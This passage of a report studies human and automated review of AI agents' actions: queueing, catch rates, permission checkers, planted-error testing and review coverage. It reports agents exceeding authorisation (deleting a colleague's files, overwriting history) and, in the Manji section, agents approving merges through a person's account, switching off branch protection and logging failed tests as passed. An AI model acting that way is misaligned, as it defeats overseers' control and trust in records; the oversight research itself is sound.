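A useful log links the proposal, evidence, decision and bank's reference number. AWS also includes the times of the notification and response, and any escalation. Cloudflare's sample table holds the decision, name, time and reason, but not the approved amount or the evidence, so no one could tell from it that a payment had changed.

| Fault | How it happens | Sign in the records |
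|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves a vague summary | The request omits the amount, account or original records | Approvals take seconds, and nobody opens the invoice image |
| The payment changes after approval | The agent rewrites the proposal | The bank's amount or account differs from the approved one |
| The company pays twice | A restart repeats the bank instruction | Two transfers share one approval |
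| Silence becomes approval | The time-out branch leads to payment | Approvals have no reviewer's name and cluster at the time limit |
| Approved work never happens | The agent loses track of it | An approval has no bank reference |
| Requests pile up unseen | They sit in a chat channel or a list of paused runs | The oldest request keeps getting older |

To prevent an unseen backlog, Elastic recommends an inbox that shows each request's age, owner, severity and target.

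### How many reviewers the queue needs

Reviewing all 10,000 invoices takes 500 hours and costs $20,000 a month, while reviewing only the largest 15%, or 1,500 invoices, takes 75 hours and costs $3,000.

Suppose each clerk has 125 hours a month for reviews, after meetings, holidays and other work. The 500 hours of reviews would then require more than four clerks. Four would have exactly 500 hours between them, so they could keep up only if the invoices arrived at perfectly regular intervals and every review took exactly three minutes. In practice, clerks lose time when the queue is empty and can't recover it when a batch arrives.

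Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who review AI output. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is:

***ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time***

Here *ρ* is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the work requires, and *c²* measures how much review times vary. The value of *c²* is 0 if every review takes three minutes, and 1 if, for example, nine out of ten take two minutes and the tenth takes twelve. The table uses *c²* = 1 and a clerk who can do 20 reviews an hour.

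| Requests per hour | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | About 5 hours |

The wait climbs so steeply because only spare capacity can clear a backlog. If ten extra invoices arrive at once, a clerk who can review 20 an hour and is at 50% load has time for ten more each hour, so he or she catches up in one hour. At 95% load, the clerk has time for only one more each hour and needs ten hours to catch up, and another batch will probably arrive before then. At 100% load, the clerk has no spare time and the queue grows without limit.

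For the full 10,000 invoices, adding a fifth clerk reduces the load from 100% to 80%. When several clerks share one queue, invoices wait less time than the table shows, but delays still climb steeply near full load. For the 1,500 largest invoices, one clerk with 125 hours has a load of 60%, and the average wait is 4.5 minutes. With only 80 hours for the same work, the average wait would rise to 45 minutes.

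These averages assume a steady flow. If half of the 1,500 invoices arrived in the last week of the month, they would take the clerk 37.5 hours. The clerk has about 30 hours a week, so more than seven hours of work would be left over.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, errors that escape review also add to the load because they come back to the same team as extra work. If each of the 80 errors that escape a full review took an hour to correct, the load on five clerks would rise from 80% to 93%. The model also predicts that busy reviewers will choose to check fewer outputs, which would let more errors through.

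A daily limit on reviews protects the reviewers but not the people waiting for approval. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, notes that the backlog can still grow when review time is capped. The expected delay is the backlog divided by the number of reviews completed per hour, so 60 waiting requests at 20 an hour mean a three-hour delay.

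What happens to a request at the time limit matters most when reviewers are overloaded. A clerk who reviews for six hours a day can handle 120 requests. If 150 arrive every day, about 30 a day will eventually reach the limit. Those payments will be late if unanswered requests are rejected by default, and will go out unreviewed if they are approved by default.

A company with too many requests can add clerks, raise the $556 limit or improve the automatic checks. n8n suggests combining requests into a single digest with separate buttons for each item, which reduces interruptions, but each review still takes three minutes. A high approval rate doesn't always mean that a step can run without approval, although n8n treats a 99% rate as a strong signal that it can, apart from spot checks. At the invoice company, only about 0.6% of payments are wrong after the ledger match, so a clerk who catches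 60% of the wrong payments and never stops a correct one approves 99.6% of requests. Dropping the reviews would still be a mistake, because reviewing payments above $556 saves more than it costs.

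## How many errors human reviewers catch, and how to measure it

The invoice example assumes that the clerk catches 60% of wrong payments. In experiments, people reviewing the work of AI agents have caught from 14% to 76% of errors, so a company that relies on someone else's figure could easily misjudge whether its reviews are worth the money. At a catch rate of 14%, the example's $2 review would prevent only about $1.10 of loss.

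### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The 14% comes from the largest of these experiments, which Anthropic ran before changing how its coding agent, Claude Code, gets permission to act. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command. Auto mode replaces the user's approval with an automated check, built on a language model, that approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company compared the two modes.

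Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

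The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
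| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 937 commands (89.0%). Adding the 1,053 human decisions would have raised that to 943 (89.6%), a gain of six.

People also stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check wrongly allowed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that it stopped. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The 5.2% is imprecise because it rests on so few commands (the range is roughly 2% to 11%), but the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people too.

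Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session, not the same people as they tired. If less careful testers tended to accumulate more prompts, that would explain part of the drop.

The 13.6% may not apply to other workplaces. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The experiment also covered only one kind of error, an obviously dangerous command, which the check is designed to recognise. A clerk who knows the suppliers might catch a far higher share of wrong invoices. The published results omit how many harmless commands the testers and the check each blocked, and Anthropic sells the product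 that performed better.

### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reports that, in everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands by reflex. The experiment supports this explanation, but the difference could have other causes.

Most commands are harmless. In Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so even a perfect reviewer might approve more than 97%. But users often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. They may prefer another approach or have changed their mind about the task.

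Users also see more when they review a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the file could contain any code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) takes this example from a collection of 290 incident reports. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of them.

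Habit and pressure are also plausible causes. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. But some people who approve freely are still paying attention. In Anthropic's usage data, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

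An approval rate therefore can't show how well people review, because it doesn't reveal how many of the approved items were wrong.

### What the automated check gets wrong

The automated check wrongly allows some actions and wrongly blocks others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version. That version automatically allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. A model checks the remaining actions using the user's messages and the agent's commands. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier commands, where an attacker could have planted instructions. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders each block.

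| Test set | Type of error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | False stops | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A false-stop rate of 0.4% can still mean that most blocks are mistaken. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the check would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be false stops. Anthropic limits the disruption by telling the agent why it was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system refers the question to a person.

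The 17% miss rate rests on only 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so at least some users stop actions of this kind. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In a later test with attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

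In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the problem of consent by running three coding agents on 128 operations tasks with ambiguous instructions and recording what each product's own permission check allowed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the check allowed it.

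The researchers then added a sentence to each request to state which files, services or jobs the agent could touch, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Product | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Unauthorised actions approved, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
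| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or anything else the agent had read. No check could have applied those rules, so a more capable model would not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more unauthorised actions with a stronger model from the same company. When the agents were told the limits at the start, they repeated all 128 tasks without proposing any unauthorised actions.

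A check does not always apply a stated rule. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised and medium risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because their effects seemed limited or reversible.

Yang and colleagues chose tasks that leave the limits unclear, so their 54% miss rate is not what to expect in everyday use. It differs from the 89% in Anthropic's experiment because the types of error differ. A model can recognise a dangerous command from its text, but only the user knows whose files they meant.

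### Why people miss errors they are looking for

Automation bias, or over-reliance on a system, can persist even when a reviewer is actively checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, one that the supplied tests did not reveal. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

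Few of them had simply skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but their checks often had little chance of finding the fault:

- In 40 cases, they tested something specific to the task.
- In 35, the test produced evidence of the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

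In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal it.

People may also review less carefully after the agent has recently succeeded. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so this is at most a hint.

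Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in half of the images, and 30% when it appeared in 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People could still tell targets from other objects just as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. Small studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be somewhat too high, but the direction was consistent. More training in what an error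 looks like may therefore help less than changing how often reviewers expect to see one.

This is a problem for layered checks, because earlier checks make errors rarer for the human reviewer. After the ledger match, about one in 167 of the payments the invoice clerk sees is wrong, instead of one in 50. The match makes the workflow safer overall, but it probably also lowers the clerk's catch rate. The size of the drop is unknown, because these experiments used letters, X-rays and luggage, not invoices.

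### Experiments in which people did better

Reviewers have caught more than half of the errors in some experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

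In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. Half of the answers were wrong, and the reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the standard display.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Share that was wrong | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
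| Anthropic | Commands | One prompt per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code | A third had a silent defect | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Actions in office work | Half | 45% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Answers from the web | Half | 54% |
| Yan, every action | A personal assistant's actions | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | Actions in office work | Half | 76% |

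The catch rate was lowest where errors were rarest, as the research on rare targets would predict. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so the table can't prove that rarity was the cause. But a company whose payments are 99% correct should be wary of relying on a catch rate from an experiment in which half the items were wrong.

Some of the "errors" are also debatable. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88% of the people who decided on every action approved it. They may have been careless or may have welcomed the call.

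### What improves review

Reducing the number of prompts has had mixed results. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled the routine actions and passed 10 of the 18 to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than users who saw all 18. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users whose attention declined with each prompt and found that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

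A clearer display can help. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved the fewest unsafe actions when the screen stated an action's combined effect. They also answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with that screen, compared with 57% with a short description. But the fuller screens were more tiring, and the combined statement had no advantage over a plain log when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen.

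Other displays mainly make reviewers feel better informed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked them to screenshots. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they caught the same number of wrong answers, 13 of 24, and when they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A company that tests a new approval screen should measure how many errors people catch with it, because speed and satisfaction can improve while the catch rate stays the same.

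Planting known errors among the real items addresses rarity more directly. Airports do this by projecting false images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method with students who searched for rare letters, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of real ones that students found from 70.5% to 78.9% and did not increase false alarms. For a second kind of target that the researchers seldom planted, the change from 66.9% to 69.9% was not statistically significant. Planted errors therefore have to resemble the real ones. If the invoice company planted only wrong amounts, its clerk might get better at spotting those but not at spotting goods that never arrived.

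The method doesn't always work. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, screening with inserted test images found no more cancers than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce misses. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

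Feedback can help or hurt, depending on when reviewers receive it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. In one of Becker's experiments, students who received feedback on the planted targets found 75% of the real ones, compared with 68% for students who did not. The invoice company should therefore tell its clerk about a planted error right away, whether the clerk caught or missed it, but it doesn't need to confirm every correct approval.

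Reviewers may also improve when they see their own results. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, and participants fixed 51.4% of silent defects in the next round, up from 27.8%. They ran additional checks about as often as before, but more of them tested the right thing. Practice may explain some of the gain.

Knowledge of the subject mattered in that study, too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a clerk who knows purchasing would check invoices better than one who knows AI, and that a specific question on the approval screen, such as whether the invoice shows a discount, would work better than a general request to check the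 payment.

### The case for keeping people

If human reviewers catch six errors beyond the 937 that an automated check catches, a company might reasonably ask why it should pay them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents as they work, because nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail and test for it in advance. This is a good reason to supervise agents, but it doesn't show that a person clicking "approve" is supervising them.

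The better argument for human review is that more computing power can't reveal what an organisation wants if nobody has said it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the checks failed mainly because nobody had specified the limits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect human review to remain necessary even as models improve, because they saw people change their idea of a correct answer while the agent was working and judge for themselves what was good enough.

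People could state their wishes in advance and leave the checking to software. Yang and colleagues' results show how well that can work, but they wrote their rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete. Yan had 35 people write their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, and overall they blocked only 40% of the overreach. The invoice company can require that a payment match its order, but it will have more trouble listing every reason to hold back a matching payment, such as a dispute that began yesterday.

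Some decisions also need a person who is accountable for them. If the company pays a supplier it is suing, "the model approved it" won't satisfy a court or an auditor. But a signature alone doesn't provide accountability, because users can remain formally responsible for work they don't understand well enough to judge, as Dissanayake and colleagues point out. The approver also needs the authority to refuse.

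Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and writes in its engineering post that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review there. The testers who caught 13.6% were hardly reviewing carefully, and the experiment did not measure how much better a careful expert does on such changes.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

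A company can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, a method also called *seeding*. For the invoice company, it works like this:

1. Collect past errors, or take correct payments and change one fact in each.
2. Keep only those that pass the ledger match, because the clerk never has to find the others.
3. Mix them into the clerk's normal queue, with complete records and no visible difference.
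4. Block them in the payment program, so that no money moves even if the clerk approves.
5. Record each decision, then tell the clerk that the item was a test.

Suppose the company plants 200 errors and the clerk catches 120. The estimated catch rate *d* is 60%, and the 95% margin of error is:

***1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07***

The true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. At $2 per review, the measurement costs $400 in the clerk's time, plus the work of preparing the errors.

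Planting all 200 errors in one month would distort the result. If the clerk reviews 1,500 payments a month and 0.6% are wrong, the queue contains about 9 real errors. Adding 200 would raise the share of wrong payments to 12%, and the clerk would soon expect to find them. Spreading them over ten months keeps the share near 2%. Even that is about three times the natural rate, so the clerk will probably catch a somewhat larger share of errors than without the test, which is a benefit if the planting continues permanently.

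An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness with one type of error. A clerk who catches 95% of wrong account numbers but 25% of missed discounts averages 60% if the test contains equal numbers of each. Catch rates for individual types are less precise because each is based on fewer planted errors. With 40 errors and a 60% catch rate, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. The company should also compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift, because Anthropic's experiment suggests that the rate may be much lower at the end.

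The company can test a second model on the same errors. Sorting the results into four groups, as in the table of Anthropic's results, shows how many errors the clerk catches but the model misses. If the company relied on the model alone, it would lose only those catches, not everything the clerk catches.

A clerk who rejects every payment has a perfect catch rate, so false stops need to be measured too. To do that, someone has to examine a sample of the real payments that the clerk blocked.

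### Auditing what reviewers approved

Planted errors test only the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought of. The company can find others by auditing a random sample of approved payments. A second person checks each payment against the original records, taking more than three minutes if needed, without seeing the clerk's reasons.

If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 300 payments, the 3/*n* rule used earlier for database deletions puts the error rate among approved payments below about 1%.

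This limits the possible loss but is weak evidence of how well the clerk catches errors. Only 0.6% of payments are wrong before the clerk sees them, so the error rate after review would be below 1% even if the clerk approved everything. In that case, a sample of 300 would still contain no errors about one time in six.

A larger audit can give a rough catch rate. Over a year, the clerk reviews 18,000 payments and, in this illustration, correctly stops 65. The company audits 1,000 of the approved payments and finds 3 wrong, which suggests that about 54 errors escaped during the year. The estimated catch rate is 65 / (65 + 54), or 55%. But three errors are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 86%. Planting 200 errors gives a much narrower range for less work, so the audit is mainly useful for revealing types of error to plant next.

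The auditor will miss errors too. If the auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate is below about 1%, assuming the auditor catches every error. If the auditor also catches only 60%, that limit rises to about 1.7% (1% divided by 0.6). Planting a few known errors in the sample gives an estimate of the auditor's catch rate to use in this correction.

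## Whether checkpoints reduce unchecked outputs at scale

A catch rate describes how well one reviewer works. The number of errors that get past a whole workflow also depends on how much the agents produce, how often they are wrong, and how much of their output reaches the reviewer:

***escaped errors = volume × error rate × (1 − coverage × catch rate)***

The share of errors that a check stops is its coverage times its catch rate. The invoice company's agents make 200 errors a month (10,000 × 2%). If clerks review every payment and catch 60% of the errors, 80 get through. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 173 get through with a clerk's approval.

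If the number of reviewers stays the same, escaped errors grow faster than volume. Suppose the company's invoices triple to 30,000 a month while the clerks still have time for 10,000 reviews. Coverage falls to a third, and escaped errors rise sixfold, from 80 to 480, even if the clerks stay as attentive as before.

The formula assumes that right and wrong outputs are equally likely to reach the check. In an earlier example, 1,000 invoices with a discrepancy contained 120 of the month's 200 errors. Reviewing only those invoices would cover 10% of payments but 60% of errors, so 128 errors would escape, compared with the 188 that the formula gives for 10% coverage. For a check aimed at risky cases, coverage should therefore mean the share of errors that reach it. Researchers studying real systems rarely know which outputs were wrong, so they measure the share of outputs instead.

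### How many outputs reach a person

Tang and colleagues classified 6,003 public n8n workflows by following connections up to six steps forward from each model step. They looked for an action that could affect an outside service, such as sending an email or writing to a database, and recorded what came between the model step and that action.

| Between the model and the outside action | Workflows | Share |
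|---|---|---|
| A human approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| Only workflow logic, such as a condition or a parser | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Neither | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model step that the search could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

A workflow counted in the first row if any of its paths had a human approval, even if other paths had none. The 2.8% may therefore overstate how many actions a person approves. But the search may also have missed approvals that developers built in other ways, because it accepted only specific evidence, such as an approval step or the phrase "wait for approval". Excluding the last two rows leaves the 4,268 workflows that could reach an outside action, of which 3.9% had a human approval.

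The second row is not a count of checked workflows, since a parser that only tidies the model's reply counts as logic even though it may let any wrong amount through. Some of the outside actions also do little harm. For example, one workflow in the study saves its replies as Gmail drafts, which a person can still read before sending.

Someone who writes a demonstration template may have no colleague to name as approver, and a company that copies the template can add one. The files also don't record how often each path runs. The 2.8% is better evidence of what new users can copy than of what companies do.

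Weng and colleagues studied 40 complete agent systems instead of templates. Of the 917 model outputs in these systems, 71% went only to the program or to other models, so no person saw them before they took effect. The figure was 73% for outputs that could determine what the program did next or run as code. In six systems, models passed text to one another in chains of up to 12 steps.

Code may still check an output that no person sees, but these systems fully enforced only 37% of the conditions they needed. People may not have reviewed the other 29% either, because a program can display an output to a user without waiting for a decision.

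### How users switch off their own checks

Users can also reduce coverage by skipping approval steps that a developer has built. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 62% includes anyone who did either even once, so the 25% better measures lost coverage.

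Standing rules remove more checkpoints. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter offers little more protection than allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other commands.

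Suppose that dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, that a quarter of sessions have no prompts, and that users catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands in the rest. The prompts would then stop about 10% of all dangerous commands. At the same rate, about 180 of the invoice company's 200 errors would go uncaught.

Users have less reason to switch off an automated check because it interrupts them less. Auto mode also ignores standing rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, so the commands they covered are checked again. Switching from manual approval to auto mode may therefore increase both coverage and catch rate, and comparing the two modes cannot separate these effects.

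Some users keep human approval for particular actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to verifying every tool call when working on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Gusto, the automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. The article treats this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't separate dangerous blocked actions from harmless ones.

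### What a comparison of flagged sessions can show

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to sharing their data for this purpose. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

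Harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and 63 in each ended in serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if the systems also flagged attempts that the automated check had already blocked.

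Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. If many of them worked like the Gusto engineer, the manual sessions included more work that could damage a live system. Another difference may favour manual approval, since Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, which may give it more chances to do damage in a single session.

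The comparison shows that serious, unrequested harm gets past manual approval in ordinary work as well as in experiments. A team can't use it to estimate how much harm changing modes would avoid.

### How much agent-written code gets a human review

Public code repositories give researchers evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company's own figures. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code that other developers can review before someone merges it into the project.

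*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, about 23% had reviews only by other agents, and 15.9% had human participation. These figures include unmerged requests and exclude developers who read the code without leaving a comment.

The low figure is partly due to the projects in which agents work. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human requests.

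*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of agents' merged requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the level for human-written requests, about 14%.

For 40.1% of agents' requests, however, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review is more common for agents' work than for human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if not. Under a strict maker–checker rule, the developer would not count, because they set the task and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

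Some projects enforce approval more strictly for agents than for people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all from the coding agent Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Without approval from someone other than the author, developers merged 12% of the ag requests and 61% of the human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work. With approval, developers merged about 95% of each group. An approval step can therefore control which agent requests get merged, even in projects where people often bypass it.

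### What more code does to reviewers

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

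| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers did more work even though these percentages fell. For every 100 requests at the start, 89 had a human review and 11 did not. By the time those 100 had grown to 310, coverage was 68%, so about 211 had a review and 99 did not. The number of reviewed requests more than doubled, but the number of unreviewed requests grew about ninefold. Reviews with a written comment also rose from 39 to about 65, although their share of all requests nearly halved.

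The evidence is less clear on whether each review also takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

Reviewers may also become less critical. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, even though the requests had not become smaller. The time before they finished a review grew 3.5-fold, which the paper attributes to longer queues.

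A second analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, although this held for only 65% of reviewers. If the cause were general improvement in the agents, approval would probably have risen mainly with the date. But as with Claude Code's permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless.

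Though they seem to conflict, these findings and the fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues report can both be true if more agent requests get a reviewer and each reviewer approves more readily. In the formula, coverage would rise while the catch rate might fall.

### Approvals that no person may have made

All these counts treat an approval from a person's account as that person's decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) tested that assumption at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads an engineering team of three. From 3 October 2026, GitHub blocked merges into the company's main code unless another account had approved the change and a required test had passed. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met both conditions.

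Recorded coverage was 100%, but for 71 of the merges (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Some of these approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, and others rested on an agent's own review. Neither GitHub nor Manji recorded which were which. Human coverage could therefore have been 73%. It could have been even lower, because one of the other engineers also used agents to read code and draft reviews.

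The account that approved changes could also alter the rules. Before 3 October, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement, merged a change and switched enforcement back on, sometimes under a recorded emergency procedure. On 1 October, a script logged four merges as passing the test, although the test had failed for three and had not started for the fourth.

An approval log can also omit the conditions attached to an approval. One engineer approved two changes on the understanding that a fix would follow, but GitHub recorded ordinary approvals and the changes were merged without the fix. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, reserving approval credentials for people, and letting only people change the protection rules. A company that calculates coverage from its approval log needs at least the separate accounts and the reserved credentials, because without them it can't tell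 from the log how many decisions people made.

### Whether review leads to fewer defects

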